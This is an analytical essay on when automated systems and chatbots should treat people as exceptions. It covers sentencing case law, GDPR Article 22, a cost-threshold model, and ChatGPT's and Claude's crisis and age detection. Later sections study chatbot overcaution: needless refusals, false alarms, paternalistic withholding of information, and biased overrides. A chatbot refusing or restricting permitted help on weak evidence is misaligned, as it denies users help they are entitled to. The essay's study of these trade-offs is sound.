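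Prediction has other limits in college admissions. A college never observes how well the applicants it rejected would have done. An admitted student may later find a tutor or take a part-time job, which the college cannot learn from an application. Cen and Raghavan also object that a college relying on predictions holds applicants responsible for the performance of earlier students who resembled them, when each applicant could do better or worse.

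An extreme example is a rule that would decide at birth whether to confine a child for life, based on a prediction of whether the child will commit murder. Even if the rule used every available fact about the newborn, the prediction would be far too uncertain to justify the confinement.

### A violation without a proven error

A defendant denied bail can't show that they would have come to court, so a right that required them to prove the decision was wrong would be useless to them.

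Cen and Raghavan avoid this problem by judging how the decision-maker reached the decision. If a court chose sentences by flipping a coin, it would violate the rights of every defendant, including those who got the correct sentence by luck, because a coin is not a fit way to make such a serious decision. A careful decision-maker, however, can make a mistake without violating anyone's rights, so a person can't overturn a decision merely by claiming to be an exception.

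The right is more practical than a rule about counterfactual harm, which would depend on whether a particular man would have recovered without a drug. Nobody can find that out, but a court can establish whether his doctor asked about his allergies.

### Sentencing by rule

American courts must consider the individual offender before imposing some of the most severe punishments. In the 1970s, many states made the death penalty mandatory for certain crimes. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court required "consideration of the character and record of the individual offender" before a death sentence. *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978) confirmed that defendants in capital cases are entitled to individualized sentencing. In *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), the court extended this requirement to life sentences without parole for juveniles, who are less culpable than adults and more likely to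 reform.

These cases cover very few defendants. Cen and Raghavan cite the legal scholar William Berry, who would extend individualized sentencing to all felonies, because a conviction can deprive people of their vote, their job and their housing long after release.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned a risk score produced by a learned rule. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The court consulted the score, whose method was a trade secret, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to an individualized sentence based on accurate information, and that it improperly took his gender into account.

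Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It said that using gender made the score more accurate, and that Loomis could have checked the information about himself. But it recommended warning judges about the limits of such scores. Cen and Raghavan reply that accuracy across many defendants couldn't show that the score suited Loomis. Checking his own record wouldn't have shown this either, since a score can be wrong about someone whose file contains no mistakes.

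Loomis's objection to the use of gender conflicts, however, with his complaint that the score was not individualized, because gender is one more feature and a score that uses it is more individualized in Cen and Raghavan's sense. Their framework helps judge whether a rule uses enough relevant information, but it gives little help in deciding which information a court should not use.

### Objections to the right

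States adopted mandatory sentences partly to make punishment more consistent. A duty to look for exceptions brings back some of the inconsistency, since two defendants with the same record may get different sentences if one judge looks harder than the other. But mandatory sentences did not remove discretion. Some juries refused to convict murderers who faced an automatic death sentence, and prosecutors gained power because their choice of charge now fixed the sentence. Prosecutors make that choice in private and rarely have to defend it.

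This reply is less effective against software, which gives the same answer whenever it receives the same inputs. But that answer may depend on which of several equally accurate models the developer happened to choose. Two people with identical files can also differ in a way that matters, and the software then treats different cases as if they were the same.

The resources needed to review individual decisions are a more serious problem. Cen and Raghavan accept that nobody can review every automated decision, so they let the required care vary with the possible harm. For disputes, they suggest a procedure modeled on American employment discrimination law. The person challenging a decision would first show that the decision-maker had neglected harm, individualization or uncertainty. The decision-maker could answer that doing better would have taken significant resources or done disproportionate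 harm to others. The challenger could then win by proposing an alternative that avoids both problems. This could work for prison sentences, but it suits a chatbot less well because most users who get bad advice will never learn that a better answer existed.

Discretion can also be biased. A judge may more easily notice the special circumstances of a defendant who resembles the judge's own children. Cen and Raghavan stress that people can consider unexpected facts, such as a defendant's volunteer work, and that bad motives are easier to detect in a person than in an algorithm. The point about motives seems optimistic, since people can hide their prejudices or be unaware of them. Requiring written reasons would help, but only evidence can show whether human overrides improve decisions overall.

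A more philosophical objection is that all judgment of individuals is statistical. A judge who considers a defendant's character also relies on experience with other defendants, and may do so less accurately than a model. If this objection is right, nobody can be judged purely as an individual, and an "individualized" decision is only one that considered more facts about the person.

Cen and Raghavan can accept most of this, because they define individualization in terms of information and don't claim that human judgment is free of generalization. They can still defend a duty to look for relevant facts and to refrain from a harmful decision when there is too much doubt to justify the harm. That duty applies equally to a judge who relies on experience. But the fact that people also generalize weakens their complaint that a prediction holds students responsible for the performance of others,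 because an admissions officer without a computer does the same.

The right is hardest to apply when every option can do serious harm. Cen and Raghavan say that a decision-maker with too many doubts should choose the less harmful option. When a court is considering whether to imprison someone, that option is fairly clear, at least if the court sets aside the danger to other people. It is much less clear for the men in the drug example, because a doctor who presumed that each man was an exception and withheld the drug would reduce recoveries from 49 to 21 in 100. In such cases, the right can require the doctor to ask what the patient wants or to order a test, but if neither is possible, it gives no reason to abandon the treatment with the better average.

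### How far the law goes

European law grants part of this right. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions when a contract makes them necessary, a law authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

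In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on the score. The word "solely" in that article had seemed to exempt any system that leaves the last step to a human. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed new wording for the article that would make it easier for companies to use its contract exception.

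Cen and Raghavan suggest measuring harm by Article 22's standard of significant effects, but the right they propose would require more than Article 22 does. The article gives people access to a human reviewer, who could look at the same score, note that it is usually accurate and reach the same decision. It doesn't require anyone to show that the score suits the person.

The EU's AI Act deals with a different problem, the exploitation of vulnerable people. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behavior, intentionally or not, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

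A chatbot that used a customer's poverty to sell them a ruinous loan could well fall under this ban. The airline chatbot that pushed a $150 voucher on a customer short of money might not, because a court could consider the loss too small to be significant harm. Neither law does much to protect a person who asks about fasting without mentioning an eating disorder, because the chatbot has given advice without making a decision about them and can hardly exploit a vulnerability it has not detected.

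## When a system should depart from its default

How sure a system should be before departing from its default depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. For example, a chatbot that suspects a user has an eating disorder is usually guessing. If it wrongly treats the user as an exception, a healthy person gets less useful advice, but wrongly giving the default answer may make someone ill.

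### The threshold

Let *p* be the chance that the user is an exception. Wrongly keeping the default does harm *h*, and wrongly departing from it costs *c*. If the right choice costs nothing, keeping the default has an expected cost of *p* × *h*, and departing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*. Departing is better when *p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is the same as

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*).

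If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If wrongly keeping the default is 19 times as bad as wrongly departing from it, the threshold is 5 percent, so a system should sometimes treat people as exceptions when they probably aren't. In general, departing is worthwhile as long as there are fewer than *h*/*c* false alarms for every real exception.

The harm *h* is how much worse the default is than the alternative, which is different from how much trouble the user is in. If a user is in serious danger but no answer would make any difference, *h* is zero.

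The harm done by a missed exception or a false alarm is hard to measure, and people will disagree about it. But the rule depends only on the ratio of the two harms, and any policy implies a ratio. A developer whose chatbot changes its answer whenever *p* exceeds 1 percent is assuming that a missed exception is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

### A rare condition and a good detector

Suppose a condition affects 0.15 percent of users, and a detector flags 95 percent of the people who have it (its sensitivity) and 1 percent of those who don't (a specificity of 99 percent). These figures and the costs below are illustrative.

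Suppose 1,500 of a million users have a condition, and a detector flags 95 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. It correctly flags 1,425 users, misses 75, and wrongly flags 9,985. Although the detector seems excellent, about seven in eight of its 11,410 flags are wrong.

The flag can still justify a response. If *h* is 20, and *c* is 1 for a mild change to the answer, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8 percent, and the system should make the change for everyone it flags. For a drastic response, such as alerting a relative, *c* might be 10. The threshold is then 10/30, or 33 percent, and a flag alone doesn't justify the response.

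These conclusions depend heavily on the specificity. At 99.9 percent, about 59 percent of the flagged users would have the condition, enough to justify even the drastic response. At 95 percent, fewer than 3 percent would have it, and even the mild change would do more harm than good.

False alarms also accumulate. If a detector with 99 percent specificity checks users every week, and its errors are independent from week to week, it will flag about 41 percent of unaffected users at least once a year. A response that barely bothers someone once may be a serious nuisance if it comes every month.

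### When to ask first

A system can also ask the user before deciding. Doctors face the same choice when they can order a test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease and showed that a test is useful only when the probability falls between them. Below the lower threshold, the disease is too unlikely to be worth testing for, and above the higher one, the doctor should treat without waiting for a test.

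Suppose a question causes the user a loss of 0.1 in time and annoyance, and everyone answers truthfully. Asking then has a lower expected loss than keeping the default when *p* is above 0.5 percent (0.1/20). It also has a lower expected loss than departing at once when *p* is below 90 percent for the mild change or 99 percent for the drastic one. Flagged users, at 12.5 percent, are well within both ranges.

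It would not make sense to ask everybody, because a million questions would do 100,000 worth of harm, while the default does only 30,000 worth to the 1,500 people with the condition. The detector is valuable even though most of its flags are wrong, because it reduces the number of people to ask from a million to 11,410.

People don't always answer truthfully, especially about illnesses they hide from others. The table shows the total loss per million users, including harm to the 75 people the detector misses. The last row shows the total if only half of the affected users disclose the condition and the system keeps the default for everyone else.

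| What the system does for flagged users | Mild change | Drastic change |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the default | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Departs from it at once | 11,485 | 101,350 |
| Asks, and everyone tells the truth | 2,641 | 2,641 |
| Asks, and half of those affected disclose | 16,891 | 16,891 |

If users answer truthfully, asking is far better than any other policy. If only half of those with the condition disclose it, the best policy depends on how drastic the change is. Among flagged users who don't disclose the condition, 6.7 percent still have it. That is above the 4.8 percent threshold for the mild change, so the system should make that change for every flagged user without asking. The threshold for the drastic change is far higher than 6.7 percent, so the system should ask and make that change only for users who disclose the condition. This finds half of the exceptions without imposing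 the drastic change on anyone else.

A user may find a question about self-harm much more intrusive than one about age, although RAISE counts them the same. In the drastic case, if half of users disclose, asking remains the best choice until the penalty for asking reaches about 1.25. Wording may also change how many people disclose. "Is there any medical reason you shouldn't fast?" is easier to answer than "Do you have an eating disorder?", though some people will say no to both.

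### Broken legs

Sometimes the system learns a fact that the rule doesn't use. In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that uses a professor's age, field and personality to predict a 90 percent chance that he will go to the movies tonight. A sensible person would ignore the formula after learning that the professor had just broken his leg.

The formula doesn't include broken legs because they are so rare that the researcher who built it never came across one. But nobody needs data on moviegoing professors with broken legs to know that this one won't go. People with serious injuries have trouble getting around, so they stay home. The broken leg is certain, the formula doesn't already account for it, and it changes the answer for an obvious reason.

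Most facts that tempt people to override a formula are less decisive. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). In nearly 100 studies, formulas had almost always done at least as well as expert judgment. In one study, a rule for diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction was right in 83 percent of new cases, while experienced clinicians were right in 58 percent. When the clinicians could see the rule's conclusion and depart from it, they improved to 75 percent, which was still worse than following it every time. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. They suggested that clinicians might beat the formula if they overrode it more rarely, though nobody had tested that properly.

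In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule it. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15 percent longer. Managers who more often hired a yellow applicant when a green one was available had workers who left sooner. A manager might accept shorter stays in return for better work, but the limited data on output gave no sign of such a benefit.

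Neither result means that people should never override a rule. The managers' exceptions were bad on average, but a few may have been real broken-leg cases. However, an override feels equally justified whether or not the exception is real, and the person who made it seldom finds out what would have happened under the rule.

A language model can take in a fact that no formula has a field for, such as a user's remark that they faint when they skip breakfast. A developer can also record every override of the default with its stated reason, which is harder to do with managers. But a model can produce a plausible reason for treating almost anyone differently, and it may repeat the same bad override for thousands of people. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models, like people, make exceptions based on facts that don't justify them. For example, one model advised most autistic users to decline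 social invitations, treating a diagnosis as if it settled what each person wanted.

An AI system's overrides would probably be better if it had to name the fact about the user that prompted each one, explain how that fact changes the effect of the advice, and check that the default doesn't already account for it. The developer could limit how often the system overrides the default and find out which overrides helped. When the default and the override are both acceptably safe, the developer could choose between them at random for borderline users and compare the outcomes. A direct test would copy the studies of clinicians by giving a model a proven formula's prediction, letting it change the prediction, and counting how many of its changes were right.

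### Crisis detection in ChatGPT

The 0.15 percent in the example comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that this share of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.15 percent seem unusually attached to the chatbot and that 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap.

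ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026. If the rate hasn't changed, about 1.5 million of them show signs of suicidal planning each week. A detector as good as the one in the example would miss 75,000 of these people and wrongly flag about 10 million others.

OpenAI doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity of its own detectors. It acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, and that even an accurate test for a disease affecting one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company's estimates are also uncertain because unsafe conversations are so rare that a small change in how it measures them can greatly change the result.

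OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* attributes some missed cases to classifiers that underestimated how serious the content was, and says the company was adjusting their thresholds. Lowering a threshold catches more of these cases but causes more false alarms.

Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training that makes the chatbot more cautious as warning signs accumulate. In rare cases, a separate model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations, which ChatGPT can consult for a limited time. In internal tests of long conversations designed to be difficult, safe responses improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. The company doesn't report the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how many failures remain.

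According to the same document, users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries. This result helps gauge how much harm false alarms do, although an average preference could hide a few people whose answers became much worse. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some may contain mistakes that carry over into later conversations.

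OpenAI adds a human check before a more drastic response. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name someone the company may notify if the user seems at risk of self-harm. When the system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, ideally within an hour. If they share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a brief message without details of the conversation.

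The review makes sense under the threshold rule. Suppose reviewers confirm 90 percent of the real cases in the example and 5 percent of the false alarms. They would confirm about 1,282 real cases and 499 false ones, raising the share of correct flags from 12.5 to 72 percent, above the 33 percent threshold for a drastic response. Because the user consented in advance, a false alarm is also less intrusive.

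Even when a flag is correct, it isn't always clear what the chatbot should say. When OpenAI asked mental health clinicians whether particular responses were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

### Guessing a user's age

ChatGPT also treats users as exceptions when it predicts they are under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the signals used for this prediction, including how long an account has existed, when the person is usually active, and their stated age. When the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the safer settings.

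Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically assigned users to ChatGPT for Teens if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). ChatGPT for Teens limits graphic violence, romantic role-play and content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and it adds study tools and parental controls.

Teenagers are much more common than users in crisis, so a flag for age is more likely to be right than a flag for crisis. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports, based on a Wall Street Journal story, that about 100 million users a week are under 18 and that the age-detection system at times mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults. If 100 million of a billion users are minors, and the system catches 88 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of adults (an invented figure), it would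 flag 88 million minors and 45 million adults, many of whom would be annoyed. About two-thirds of the flagged users would be minors.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from adults who were stuck with teen settings and saw the age check as an invasion of privacy. OpenAI admits that its age prediction "is not perfect", but its announcements and help page don't give the threshold or the error rates.

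An adult misclassified as a teenager can appeal. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the user sends a live selfie or an identity document (possibly both in Italy) to Persona, an outside company that deletes them within seven days. The account keeps working with teen protections in the meantime. However, according to the page as of late November 2026, verification was not available for every account, and a fault showed the option to some mobile users who couldn't use it.

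An adult wrongly given teen settings has a reason to appeal, but a teenager wrongly given adult settings usually doesn't, so appeals correct the first mistake much better than the second. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that if the system wrongly removes the protections from a teenager's account, only the teenager can verify their age. A parent who notices the mistake can only ask them to do it. A developer that judged its system by the number of appeals would therefore see mostly false alarms and might raise the threshold for applying teen settings too far.

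### What outside testers found

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, and its funders include some AI companies. The institute tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch, often repeating the same ones.

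Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that testers tried to get accounts registered to adults switched to the teen version. Over a week, they sent about 1,000 messages about things like puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT mentioned that age in its reply, but none of the accounts switched. The testers may have looked like adults by other measures, such as when they were online, and a week may be too short for a system that tracks habits over time. Still, the system that sets the protections didn't act on the most relevant information, the user's stated age, even though it was in the conversation.

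The results were also mixed for accounts with the teen protections. ChatGPT refused sexual role-play and more often told teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But in cases where clinicians thought a crisis resource was warranted, it named a hotline in 23 percent of answers, down from 33 percent before the launch. Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68 to 58 percent. By the Youth AI Safety Institute's overall count, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals it should have made.

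Parents can ask for alerts when a teenager whose account is linked to theirs seems to be in serious danger. More than a dozen new accounts produced no alerts, even when a tester wrote about planning to end their life. Four alerts arrived, all for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. OpenAI later disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, but Fowler says they also failed long after that.

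Waiting for more evidence can be reasonable, because alerting a parent may do real damage if the alert is wrong or if the trouble is at home. But an explicit statement about planning suicide raises both the chance that the user is in danger and the harm of doing nothing, so a system should not let weeks of milder messages outweigh it.

### How other companies treat minors

Anthropic doesn't have a teen version of Claude and requires users to be at least 18. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says that the company disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor, and reinstates them if the user passes an age check by Yoti, an outside company. An adult wrongly identified as a minor therefore loses all access to Claude until they pass the check, whereas on ChatGPT they would lose only some content. If both companies thought failing to identify a teenager was equally harmful, Anthropic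 should need stronger evidence before acting, but it doesn't say how much it requires.

The check itself can fail people who are unusual in some way. In *Help with age verification*, a thread on a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, one person describes struggling with the face scan and then with a code they had to scan from a second device. They got in partly because they had enough sight to find the code. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports wider annoyance with Claude's identity checks.

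Anthropic uses a milder response for users who may be suicidal. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a classifier that shows a banner with helplines on Claude.ai. The classifier also responds to fiction about suicide, so it must show the banner to many people who are in no danger, but they can ignore it and carry on.

The same document reports that the Claude 4.5 models, which newer ones have since replaced, made errors in both directions in the company's own tests. They responded appropriately to about 99 percent of single messages with clear signs of risk and refused fewer than one in 1,000 harmless requests on related topics. In longer conversations, where the signs were often less clear, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 percent of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78 percent. Common Sense Media found that Claude offers crisis resources when users signal self-harm,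 but that it can't reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer someone elsewhere.

*Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (Koh, 2026) compares Character.AI and Google. Character.AI has banned open-ended chats for under-18s since 2025. Google has protections for younger users of Gemini, but people can use Gemini without an account, so Google may not know their age.

Koh also cites a proposal by the communication researcher Zhang Renwen to make the youth filters the default for everyone, which would remove the need to guess anyone's age. If one user in ten is a minor, the threshold rule supports a filter for all users when the harm it prevents for a minor is more than nine times the burden it places on an adult. A filter on viral challenges that injure people may well meet that condition, but one that stops adult novelists from writing violent scenes is much less likely to.

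### Missed cases and paternalism

*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports on Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29. She had told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but had not told her therapist, parents or best friend. When someone confides only in a chatbot, nobody else can correct its mistake, so missing a case can do very great harm.

This doesn't mean a system should raise the alarm at the slightest sign. Some people may confide in a chatbot because it won't tell anyone. If they learn that a dark joke can lead to a call to their family, they may stop mentioning such thoughts, and the system will then miss people it would otherwise have found. Estimates of the harm from a false alarm should include this effect, which may harm someone else in a later conversation. Opt-in features like Trusted Contact reduce the problem but don't protect people who never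 sign up.

Another objection applies even when the system correctly identifies an exception. An adult with an eating disorder has a right to information about fasting, and a chatbot that withholds it overrules their judgment about their own life. The threshold rule can account for this only if it includes harm to real exceptions as well as to people wrongly flagged. If a real exception loses freedom worth *d* when the system departs from its default, the benefit of departing falls from *h* to *h* − *d*, and the threshold rises.

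Freedom should count for less with a 13-year-old, or with someone whose illness has temporarily impaired their judgment, than with an adult who has thought the matter through. If the chatbot says "I'm leaving out the fasting schedule because of what you said about bingeing," the user can object or explain. The argument for paternalism is weakest when the chatbot changes the answer secretly, because the user then has no chance to respond and may not even notice the change.

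Developers may not weigh the two mistakes fairly. Fowler counts at least a dozen lawsuits that accuse ChatGPT of fueling delusions or contributing to self-harm or suicide, whereas hardly anyone sues over an unnecessary warning. That could make a company too cautious. But users who find a chatbot patronizing may leave, which gives the company a reason to be less cautious than it should be. Publishing the thresholds and error rates would let outsiders judge which pressure has more influence.

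### Choosing among responses

A system usually has options between its normal answer and a drastic step. The table compares six responses to the flagged users in the example, 12.5 percent of whom have the condition. The costs are again invented. The "benefit" is the harm that a response prevents for an affected user, which varies because a caveat won't stop everyone it warns. The last column is the average gain over keeping the default.

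| Response | Cost to an unaffected user | Benefit to an affected user | Threshold | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a one-sentence caveat | 0.02 | 4 | 0.5% | +0.48 |
| Ask a question (half disclose) | 0.1 | 10 | 1% | +1.15 |
| Add a referral to the answer | 0.2 | 8 | 2.4% | +0.82 |
| Change the answer | 1 | 20 | 4.8% | +1.62 |
| Refuse | 3 | 8 | 27% | −1.63 |
| Alert someone else | 10 | 20 | 33% | −6.25 |

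The threshold shows when a response is better than the default, but not which response is best. A caveat is worthwhile at much lower probabilities than a changed answer, but at 12.5 percent the changed answer does more good. At 2 percent, the changed answer would do more harm than good, and asking the question would be best. A system can also combine responses, for example by adding a caveat and asking a question.

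A system can add a caveat without knowing which users it applies to. If an answer about fasting mentions that it can be dangerous for people who take insulin or have had an eating disorder, those users can recognize themselves without telling the chatbot anything. This makes a caveat one of the few ways to reach exceptions the system can't identify. It won't help people who don't think of themselves as ill, and if every answer comes with five warnings, users will stop reading them.

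Referrals also take up other people's time. *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people* (Casey, 2026) describes an Irish messaging service that is hearing from more young people referred by chatbots. They arrive in greater distress than others and take longer to calm down. That suggests many of these referrals are justified, but a service with limited staff would have less time for these young people if chatbots also sent it millions of false alarms.

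In this example, refusing does worse than doing nothing, even though it looks cautious. Unaffected users get no answer, and an affected user may find the same information on a website that offers no help. Refusing makes more sense when the information itself is dangerous, such as a lethal dose, but even then a bare refusal isn't enough.
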